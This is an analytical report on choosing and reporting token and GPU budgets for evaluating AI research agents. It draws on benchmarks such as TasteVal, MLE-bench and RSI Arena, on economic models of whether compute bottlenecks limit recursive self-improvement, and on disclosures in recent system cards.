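cost saving = what people would have to spend to match the agent − what the agent spent

In the apple-picking example, the company should stop the agent after spending about $1,790, when it has picked a third of the apples. Paying a person to pick as many would cost about $4,050, so the company saves about $2,260. The expenditure horizon is $5,070, more than twice the saving.

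METR says the cost saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better, but that the horizon is easier to explain and estimate. The saving depends on the exact shape of the agent's curve, which a few noisy steps can change. When the agent makes nearly all its progress at the very start and then stops, the two measures are almost the same.

METR doesn't give a cost saving for its speedrun agents, but the horizons for Opus 4.8, the spending levels at which people overtake it, set an upper limit. Up to $3,300 of spending, its speedup was never more than 1.32 per cent. People gaining 1 per cent per $1,000 overtook it at $120, so beyond that its speedup was always less than 1 per cent for each $1,000 spent. It must have spent at least $1,320 to reach 1.32 per cent. People gaining 0.4 per cent per $1,000 would have needed $3,300, so the saving can't have been more than about $2,000.

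### When agents stay ahead

METR's agents ran on models that newer ones have since replaced. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out too late for the test, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The horizon also depends heavily on the problem, so the same model can look much better on a different one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight new AI research tasks. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the coding. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The human baseline was the best expert attempt on each task.

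The main measure is the compute multiplier, the GPU time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including tokens and GPU time, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, including their pay at $119 an hour.

If Opus 5.5 matches the best expert for a few hundred dollars, its curve and the human one haven't crossed by $9,000, the largest budget any expert had. They might cross at a higher budget if people continued to improve and the model didn't. For such cases, METR suggests dividing what people spend to reach a fixed score by what the agent spends to reach it. At the experts' final score, this ratio averages about 32 for Opus 5.5, although results varied widely between tasks.

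Better models explain only part of the difference between the speedrun and TasteVal. People overtook Opus 4.8 at $3,300 in the speedrun, but on TasteVal the same model had a multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78), close to the best experts. It used an average of $190 in tokens per attempt, plus at most $100 for 40 GPU-hours at the study's price of $2.50 per hour. That is about 3 per cent of what the best experts cost.

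The TasteVal tasks suit agents in several ways. Nobody had worked on them before, so easy improvements were still available, and agents could usually get a score within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older Claude models on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The speedrun also gives quick scores, but people and agents had already been making the easy improvements to it for almost two years.

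### People working with agents

The expenditure horizon compares spending a budget on people with spending it on agents, but AI companies mostly use the two together. METR sketches a third curve for people who work with agents. If they choose well when to use an agent, this curve should lie above the curves for people alone and agents alone. METR notes that people don't always choose well, citing a study by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which people performed worse with AI help than without it.

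Some evidence suggests that people and agents working together now speed up research considerably. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a later investigation of Anthropic by METR, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the speedup. An agent that soon runs out of ideas when working alone, as on the speedrun, can still be valuable to someone who keeps supplying new ones.

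A speedup of this kind doesn't account for the cost of the agents. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that its researchers' median spending on coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026. If a researcher's time costs $150 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, half as much as the agents. A comparison at equal cost would therefore compare one researcher using $2,400 of agents a day with three researchers using none. METR says that an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but difficult to organise.

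## How can one test whether compute is the bottleneck?

The claim that compute is the bottleneck can mean that an agent in an evaluation would have scored higher with more tokens or GPU time. It can also mean that compute limits AI research as a whole, so that adding researchers, whether people or agents, would speed it up very little. Either claim can be true without the other. An agent with $20 may run out of money on a problem for which most companies have GPUs to spare. Another agent may finish a small test with half its budget left while researchers at the company that built it wait for GPUs.

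An evaluator can test the claim about a single agent in several ways, though each can mislead when used alone.

| Check | Points to a shortage of compute | Points to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Plot score against spending | The curve is still rising at the cap | The curve went flat well before the cap |
| Raise tokens and GPU-hours separately | The score rises with one or both | The score stays the same |
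| See what was left over | The agent ran out of something while still improving | The agent stopped with plenty of everything |
| Ask the graders | They would raise the grade after certain further experiments | They object to the method or the reasoning |
| Supply a better plan, with the same budget | The budget runs out partway through the plan | The score rises |

### More time and more hardware on MLE-bench

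*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of the effects of both time and hardware. It gave agents 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An agent earned a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries, such as in the top 10 per cent for contests with at least 1,000 teams. The standard set-up was OpenAI's GPT-4o in AIDE, a harness built for such contests, with 24 hours and one A10 GPU. The table shows the results when the researchers changed one part of this set-up.

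| Set-up | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|
| Standard | 8.7% |
| No GPU | 9.1% |
| Two GPUs | 10.2% |
| 100 hours | 11.8% |
| Six separate attempts, counting a medal in any of them | 17.0% |
| OpenHands, a general-purpose harness | 4.4% |
| MLAB, another general-purpose harness | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview as the model | 16.9% |

The curve was still rising at 24 hours, by about 1.5 points for each doubling of the time. This doesn't show which resource was limiting the agent, because an agent that works for longer also uses more tokens and GPU-hours, and Chan and colleagues had also raised the maximum number of solutions that AIDE could draft from 500 to 5,000. Six fresh attempts took 144 hours in total, less than 1.5 times as long as the single long run, and added more than twice as many points. But the grader picked out the medal-winning attempt, and the agent couldn't have done that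 by itself. During the long run, the medal count sometimes fell because AIDE chose badly among its own solutions.

Adding a second GPU made no clear difference, since the gain was 1.5 points with a standard error of about 2. In the logs the researchers read, GPT-4o never tried to use the extra GPU, so the trial can't show whether it would have helped an agent that did. Agents also rarely considered how long their code would take to run, and some ended their runs early by overloading memory or disk.

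The run without a GPU is more informative. Removing the GPU didn't measurably lower the score, so this agent was getting almost no benefit from it. An evaluator can use the same approach on an expensive task, where halving the budget costs much less than doubling it. If halving the budget doesn't change the score, doubling it probably won't either.

### Changing tokens and GPU time separately

An evaluator has to vary the token budget and GPU-hours independently to find out which one limits an agent's score. Suppose an agent gets either $100 or $400 for tokens, and either 10 or 40 GPU-hours. The table gives invented scores for four agents under each combination.

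| | $100 and 10 GPU-hours | $400 and 10 GPU-hours | $100 and 40 GPU-hours | $400 and 40 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 41 | 55 | 56 |
| Agent B | 40 | 54 | 41 | 56 |
| Agent C | 40 | 42 | 43 | 60 |
| Agent D | 40 | 41 | 40 | 41 |

Agent A was short of GPU time, Agent B was short of tokens, and Agent C was short of both. More tokens alone would let Agent C plan experiments but not run them, and more GPU time alone would leave it without enough tokens to design experiments or study the results. An evaluator who raised only one budget at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much to Agent C. Agent D needed something other than GPU time or tokens, such as a better harness or better ideas.

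The size of the joint effect is

score with both increases − score with more tokens − score with more GPU time + score with neither

For Agent C, this is 60 − 42 − 43 + 40 = 15 points. For the others, it is 0 or 1.

Measuring the joint effect takes many runs. If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, and the evaluator does four runs of each combination, the estimate has a standard error of 8 points, so even Agent C's 15 points could be due to chance. Sixteen runs of each combination would reduce the standard error to 4 points, but those 64 runs could cost $640,000 at METR's limit of $10,000 a run. The evaluator also needs separate caps for tokens and GPU time, because an agent with one shared budget decides how to divide the money.

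A cheaper approach is to compare agents that chose to use different amounts of compute. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to train a model. It measured how far each model closed the gap to a reference model, NVIDIA Instruct, on 12 benchmarks, and also had people rate the models. The number of GPU-hours used had a correlation of −0.01 with benchmark progress and −0.21 with the ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to those from Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which used about 1,000 each.

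Extra GPU time could still help a particular agent despite these correlations. More capable agents may need fewer experiments, which would hide the benefit of running more. With only ten agents, a correlation of −0.21 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. GPT-6 Astra, whose model made the most progress on the benchmarks, closing a median of 76 per cent of the gap, may have been short of tokens instead. It used nearly all of its API credit, $288, but wasn't among the four agents that used more than 90 per cent of their GPU-hours.

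### What was the agent waiting for?

If an agent leaves money unspent, that is good evidence that the cap didn't stop it. Two CRUX agents, for example, left more than half their API credit unused. An exhausted budget is weaker evidence that the agent needed more, because it may have wasted some of what it had. The agents in ComputeWise spent only about half their GPU time on work they needed.

Waiting times can show which resource limits the speed of a run. The Athanor agents spent most of their time waiting for training jobs and tests. Zhou and colleagues report that the GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1 per cent of the time. The campaign would therefore have been much shorter with faster training but only slightly shorter with a faster model.

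Inefficient software accounted for some of that training time. GPUs spent 155 hours almost idle because each step of reinforcement learning had to wait for the longest answer in its batch, and starting jobs took about 90 hours. Better software could have saved part of this time without more GPUs.

But the resource that limits how fast agents work doesn't always limit their final score. If the Athanor agents slowed down because they tried too few different ideas, more GPUs might only have brought them to the same result sooner.

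For research without an automatic score, an evaluator can ask the graders whether more experiments would change their verdict. The two CRUX reviewers, one for each paper, gave different answers. The question is more useful if graders name the experiments they want, because the evaluator can then estimate what these would have cost and compare that with the agent's remaining budget. If they would have cost $200 and the agent finished with $1,800, the cap wasn't the reason for leaving them out. Running the experiments and asking for a new grade would be better, because reviewers may be wrong about what would change their minds.

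### A better plan with the same budget

Before attributing a low score to the agent, an evaluator should check that a good solution fits within the budget. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each withheld method back into ResearchGym's code and came close to the published scores. The benchmark's set-up could therefore run a successful method, although this doesn't show that the budget was large enough for an agent to search for one. They also gave the GPT-5 agent hints, which served as a better plan. Its scores rose but stayed well below the published ones, so a lack of ideas explained only part of the gap.

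TasteVal tests the effect of a better plan more directly, because a separate agent does all the coding. To calculate the compute multiplier, Jaffe and Sherburn compare how many GPU-hours two runs took to reach the lower of their final scores. They count the full 40 GPU-hours for the run that ended at that score, and only the GPU-hours the better run used to first reach it. With a multiplier of 2.3, Claude Opus 5.5 needs about 17 GPU-hours to match the best expert's result after 40.

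Better planning and more GPU time can therefore substitute for each other, at least within TasteVal's limits. Someone who chooses experiments twice as well gets the same result as someone who has twice as long on the same GPU. Using two GPUs at once isn't equivalent to using one for twice as long, because parallel experiments give a researcher fewer chances to learn from one result before planning the next. Extra GPU time also can't make up for worse planning once the weaker plan stops improving results.

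The multiplier can exaggerate small differences in quality. Suppose an expert gains only one point in the last 20 hours. A model that is one point ahead of the expert at the halfway mark then gets a multiplier of 2. In TasteVal, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. This exaggeration may help explain the difference.

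### Can ten times the labour make up for fixed compute?

Testing the claim about AI research as a whole would mean varying compute and staff across entire companies. Economists instead describe research with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common one is

*Y* = (*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

where *Y* is research output, *K* is compute, *L* is labour, *a* is the weight on compute, and *r* determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is

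*s* = 1 / (1 − *r*)

When *s* is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so a company can make up for a lack of compute with more or better researchers. When *s* is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of either limits how much the other can add to output. When *s* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*). Doubling both inputs doubles output for any value of *s*.

The table shows how far output rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with *a* = 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

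| *s* | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If *s* is 0.5, a company can at most double its output by adding researchers. If *s* is near 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra researchers have no compute to work with.

The result also depends on *a*, the weight on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If *a* is 2/3 and *s* is 1, ten times the labour multiplies output by only 2.2, compared with 3.2 in the table.

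### Why one dataset gives two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *s* from how AI companies spend their money. They wanted to know whether AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion, in which better AI software provides more AI researchers, who improve the software ever faster, without any additional chips. They model the speed of improvement as

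θ × *A*^φ × *Y*^λ

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *Y* is the research output defined above, θ is a constant, φ reflects whether further improvements get easier or harder to find, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.

If *s* is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu think this is possible. If *s* is below 1, fixed compute eventually stops research output from growing, so φ alone would have to exceed 1. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

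To estimate *s*, they assume that companies get their research done as cheaply as possible. The production function then implies

ln(*K*/*L*) = *s* × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should grow by a factor of 2^*s*. With an *s* of 2.58 it would grow sixfold, and with an *s* of 0 it wouldn't change. Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

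Their first model uses raw compute and gives an *s* of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Their second uses the number of experiments the size of a frontier training run that a company could perform, and gives an *s* of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value near 0 would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

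An invented example shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and both the compute for a frontier training run and the research compute per employee grow 100-fold. Measured in raw compute, *s* is 2, because compute per employee grew 100-fold as its price fell tenfold relative to wages. But each frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number per employee, so *s* is 0 when measured in experiments.

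The right choice depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives the same answer, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but assume that how much smaller the experiments can be doesn't change over time. An AI system that was better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would ease the bottleneck in a way their estimate doesn't capture.

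They see merit in both models. The raw-compute model has better data. But adding the size of frontier training runs to the regression changes the estimate completely, which it shouldn't do if raw compute is the right measure.

However, an assumption about research compute seriously weakens the estimate near zero. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year. Only the number of employees can then respond to prices in the second model, so the estimate is poor evidence of how companies trade experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

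They also repeated the analysis with different data and methods.

| Version | *s* with raw compute | *s* with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for outside influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

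Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make labour and compute complements instead of substitutes. In practice, the difference from 1 is small. With *a* = 0.5, ten times the labour would raise output about 2.9 times, and the ceiling on output would be more than 300 times the starting level. Estimates from raw compute are therefore consistent with either a very distant bottleneck or none.

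Other parts of the data are weak. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the estimates of each company's mix of GPUs are partly guesswork.

### How later models treat experiment compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that AI companies settle the question by giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be the earlier two-by-two test at company scale. Using agents for the extra labour would make the test cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

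Asking managers about doubling the number of researchers would reveal a severe bottleneck but not a moderate one. With *a* = 0.5, twice the researchers would raise output by 8 per cent if *s* is 0.1, 33 per cent if it is 0.5, and 46 per cent if it is 2. Few managers could reliably tell 33 per cent from 46. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the last two cases better, since output would rise to 1.8 times its current level if *s* is 0.5 and 4.3 times if it is 2, but managers would have less experience on which to base an answer.

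Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much AI would have to help research for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would need to raise total research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, that would be about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

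Accounting for experiment compute would lower the figure further, because the engineers were describing only their own work, not all of research. If labour has a weight of one-third and *s* is 1, making labour four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per point. With a lower *s*, the figure would be lower still.

A shortage of training compute could also hold back progress, even if experiments needed little compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that better algorithms have mostly helped large models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, the improvements they studied made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but without the changes whose benefit depends on scale, the gain was about 2.6 times. If this pattern continues, a company with fixed compute would eventually have better algorithms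 than it had the compute to use.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a counterargument. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a small scale, as many university researchers already do.

*Efficiency vs Capability* models an explosion as requiring AI to improve fast enough both in the share of research tasks it can do and in how much research it produces per unit of inference compute. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. The paper cautions that this figure isn't a probability. It also notes that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model", so the result can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion.

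The paper's data suggest that experiment compute could matter a great deal. Its central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above the required 1. This is the growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by that of research staff (0.86). When experiment compute also counts as a research input, the paper puts the growth rate of inputs at 1.15, and the ratio falls to 0.80, below the required 1. The simulations include input growth this high, but only as the top of the range.

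### From small tests to frontier research

Most evaluations of research agents use small models, so each experiment uses little compute. If progress at the frontier depends on much larger experiments, these evaluations may understate an agent's skill and still overstate how much it would add to a company's research. If *s* is 0.1 and compute stays fixed, a company that uses agents to increase its research labour tenfold raises its research output by only 8 per cent.

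The speedrun contributor who said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck was working on a model that trains in under two minutes. They might answer differently about a model that takes months to train.

Agents could still help a company that is short of compute if they choose better experiments. In the production function, adding agents increases *L*, but better research judgement works like an increase in *K*, because the company learns more from each GPU-hour. If *s* is 0.1, a tenfold increase in labour would raise output to only 1.08 times its original level. If better judgement also made each GPU-hour worth 2.3 times as much, output would rise to about 2.5 times its original level.

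It is unknown whether TasteVal's multiplier carries over to frontier research, because its tasks are small and give quick feedback. In a calculation they call naive, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The estimated probability that better research judgement alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. That forecast assumes the multiplier reflects how well models choose experiments at the frontier, where a single experiment can use far more than TasteVal's entire 40 GPU-hours.

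## How should a budget be chosen and reported?

The right budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For a safety decision, the evaluator needs to know the most an agent could do. A company choosing between agents and staff needs to know what each achieves for the same money, and ranking models requires testing them all on equal terms. Evaluators have four main rules for setting a budget, and none suits all of these purposes.

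| Rule | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget until the score levels off | Finding the most an agent can do | Expensive, and a poor harness can cause a false plateau |
| Match the full human cost | Choosing between agents and staff | Few projects record what people spent |
| Ask the original researchers what the question needs | Open research with no automatic score | Researchers can't easily guess how many tokens an agent will use |
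| Give every model the same cap | Ranking models | The ranking may change at a different cap |

Safety evaluators have the strongest reason to look for a plateau in performance, because someone who misuses a model may spend far more than a benchmark allows. Low-budget tests matter too because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they show what people with little money could do. What counts as a low budget also changes as prices fall. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Opus 5.5 costs 20 per cent less per token than Opus 5, and that the price of rereading text the model has recently processed fell by 60 per cent.

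For a staffing decision, the full human cost is a natural upper limit on the agent's budget, as in Becker's second definition of adequate labour. A company has no reason to spend more on an agent than people would charge for the same result. The company also needs results at smaller budgets, because the agent may be the better choice only below its expenditure horizon.

The CRUX team's rule of asking the original researchers is useful when there is no score to plot and therefore no visible plateau. Researchers know roughly how many GPU-hours their experiments take. But their estimates are for a question they have already worked on, and an agent may spend much of its budget on ideas they would never try. GPT-5.6 Sol used up $3,000 this way before it could run larger experiments.

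The effect of giving every model the same cap depends on the cap's unit. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an analysis of evaluation costs, lists prices of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini could therefore read 150 times as much text as Claude under the same dollar cap, while Claude could spend 150 times as much money on reading under the same token cap. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets, which also shows whether the ranking changes with the budget.

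### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. A low score above that budget is better evidence that the model can't do the tasks, because an agent with a smaller budget may just have run out of tokens.

AISI hasn't published a method yet, but the paper by McFadyen and colleagues contains a test that could serve as a starting point. It measures how fast the score is still rising when the agent reaches its cap:

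growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, gives the gain per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues count growth of less than 1 percentage point as a plateau.

That threshold is very sensitive to chance. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes among the 500 attempts are enough to count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks, a single late success gives a growth rate of 5.5 points. This may explain odd results on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to still be improving only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

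The test can also indicate a plateau too early. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who scored only full completions and stopped at 20 million would have seen scores of zero at every budget. Counting how many of the 32 steps each agent completed avoids this, because the score can rise long before the agent finishes.

Even a real plateau applies only to the model tested. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest model levelled off, but McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps. Evaluators therefore have to recheck the minimum informative budget for each new model.

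The time a task takes a person can provide a first guess at the token budget. Suppose an agent needs 3 million tokens for a task that takes a person two hours. With AISI's exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, a 20-hour task would need 15 to 30 million tokens, so a 10-million-token cap would reveal little about whether the agent can do it. The evaluator should allow more than the estimated 15 to 30 million, because the exponent describes only the successful runs that used the fewest tokens.

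### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

AISI is also developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, but it has not yet published a method for this either. The simplest approach would be to plot scores against the logarithm of spending and extend the line.

In the Athanor campaign, a straight line through the agents' best scores at $1,100 and $2,400 predicts a score of about 79 at $10,300, but they reached only about 66. On The Last Ones, a straight line would instead underestimate the agents' scores at larger budgets, because a line through several zeros predicts another zero.

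Low-budget runs also can't reveal problems that appear only in long runs, such as an agent losing important details each time the harness summarises its record. An evaluator can check a forecast by running a few tasks at the full budget and comparing the results. If they differ from the forecast, the forecasts for the remaining tasks deserve little trust. Evaluators should always report forecasts separately from measured scores, and give the forecast errors for tasks that have both.

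### What evaluations cost and who can pay

Large budgets and repeated runs are expensive. The table shows Hugging Face's estimates of the cost of evaluating one agent once, assuming $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $1.50 for an A10.

| Evaluation | What the agent does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | seven tasks, eight hours each | $140 to $840 |
| ResearchGym | five tasks, three attempts at each | $540 to $1,260 |
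| MLE-bench | 75 contests, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, 12 hours each | about $9,500 |

The RE-Bench figures match the cost of 56 to 336 GPU-hours alone, so they seem to leave out the cost of tokens. They also leave out the human baseline. At $150 an hour, the experts' 71 eight-hour attempts would cost about $85,000, at least 100 times as much as the agent's GPU time.

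One attempt at all 75 MLE-bench contests, at 24 GPU-hours each, takes 1,800 GPU-hours and costs $2,700. Running OpenAI's o1-preview costs another $2,800, for 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. At Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 and $20 per million, the same tokens would cost $810, but the GPU bill would stay the same. Lower token prices therefore do less to cut the cost of tests in which agents train models. Some of the GPU spending may also be unnecessary, since GPT-4o did as well on MLE-bench without a GPU.

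Current models can still be expensive to test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports that it cost $8,708 to run Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting on the ten evaluations in the company's index. Of that, $5,200 was for the 260 million tokens the model wrote.

Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is, but they multiply these costs. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost about $76,000, and three runs for each of six models over $150,000. Hugging Face says that university groups, journalists and government safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. If only AI companies can afford reliable tests, outsiders can't properly check the companies' claims.

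Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, one agent scored 28.5 per cent for $2,828, while another scored 57.6 per cent for $1,686.

Evaluators can save some money by using fewer tasks. On question-answering tests, Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut costs 100-fold or more and still ranked the models in almost the same order. On agent benchmarks, the best method cuts costs only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. It keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70 per cent of the time. This method is poorly suited to studying budgets, because it drops the hardest tasks, which agents can often solve only with more compute.

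No general method makes tests that involve training models cheaper. Replaying recorded training runs, as in ComputeWise, makes them much cheaper, but then an agent can only choose experiments that someone has already run. Hugging Face's main suggestion is to share full results in a common format, so that researchers don't pay for the same evaluation several times. For budgets, this would be especially useful if the logs included token counts, because other researchers could then estimate an agent's score at any smaller cap without rerunning it.

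Published costs are comparable only if they use the same price basis. Many developers charge less for the part of an agent's record that the model has already processed, known as cached text. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-running assistants, reports that the agents it tested cost $3,114 without this discount and $1,394 with it.

### What recent system cards disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's tests and safeguards, includes five tests of whether the model could help automate AI research. The table shows the limits OpenAI gives in its text on these tests.

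| Test | Task | Limits given | Not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | None | Tokens, GPU time, clock time |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | None | Tokens, chip time, clock time |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model | One H100 | Tokens, clock time |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small raw model | One H100 for five hours | Tokens |
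| MLE-Bench Revised | Build models for 72 data-science problems | Up to three scored submissions | Tokens, GPU time, clock time |

The missing limits matter most for the debugging test. GPT-6 Astra solved 78 per cent of the problems, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. Readers can't tell whether the model failed on the rest because they were too hard or because it ran out of budget. OpenAI says its researchers took hours to days to fix the original bugs, but this is too vague for a cost comparison.

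PostTrainBench Lite cuts the original ten-hour limit to five hours. This could hide differences between models, since only some agents kept improving after five hours on the full version. Scores are also capped at 1, which an agent gets for matching the developer's own version of the model, so the results can't show how much better than that version an agent does.

Scores on MLE-Bench Revised depend on a second unstated budget. OpenAI used a harness with extra inference compute to produce strong solutions, then ranked each model's ordinary solutions against them. A model's score would fall if OpenAI used more compute on the comparison solutions, even if its own solutions stayed the same.

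OpenAI reports budgets more fully in the card's section on hacking. For a test in which agents turn known software flaws into working attacks, it shows the success rate at different numbers of output tokens. For a reverse-engineering test, when it reports the best of four attempts, it counts the tokens from all four. It also says that Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on a browser, in a set-up that allowed up to 64 subagents. The company could report its AI research tests this way too.

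Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's research staff, and says that outside tests support this. In one of those tests, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR calls its evaluation preliminary. The access period is also a kind of cap. A single CRUX run took up to six days, so an evaluator with two weeks has little time to repeat a run that long or fix a faulty harness.

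Small reporting errors can change what a result means. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 by replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". Readers of the first version might have attributed a low score to a cap that did not exist.

Companies may also withhold the most relevant evidence. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's later investigation of the company. Outsiders therefore can't use it to check how much a shortage of compute is slowing the company's research.

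### A budget worked out from start to finish

Suppose two engineers at a company have changed the training of a small speech-transcription model so that it makes 8 per cent fewer errors. An evaluator wants to know whether an agent could have done as well for the same money. The agent starts from the same code and can read the same published papers, but can't see the engineers' solution. All the numbers in this example are invented except the prices.

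The evaluator begins with the human cost, at $150 an hour for labour and $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Work | Hours | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and discussion before the first experiment | 12 | 0 | $1,800 |
| Ideas that failed | 36 | 300 | $6,150 |
| The idea that worked | 12 | 100 | $2,050 |
| Total | 60 | 400 | $10,000 |

The agent's largest budget is therefore $10,000, which must cover its tokens, its GPU time and any staff time spent supervising it. If the evaluator had counted only the spending on the idea that worked, the agent's budget would have been about $2,000. Neither budget includes upstream research.

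Next, the evaluator checks that the agent can actually spend this money. Suppose it runs on Opus 5.5, and at each step it rereads 60,000 cached tokens, adds 2,000 new ones to the cache and writes 1,000. At the prices Franzen reports, which are $0.20, $5 and $20 per million, a step costs

$0.012 + $0.010 + $0.020 = $0.042

Without caching, a step would cost about $0.27. With caching, an agent that takes a step every 20 seconds uses about $181 of tokens a day. With one GPU and a five-day limit, it could spend only about $1,200, so the $10,000 cap would have no effect. The evaluator instead allows up to 16 GPUs for ten days. Using all 16 for the full ten days would cost about $11,400, so the agent would reach the cap before the time limit.

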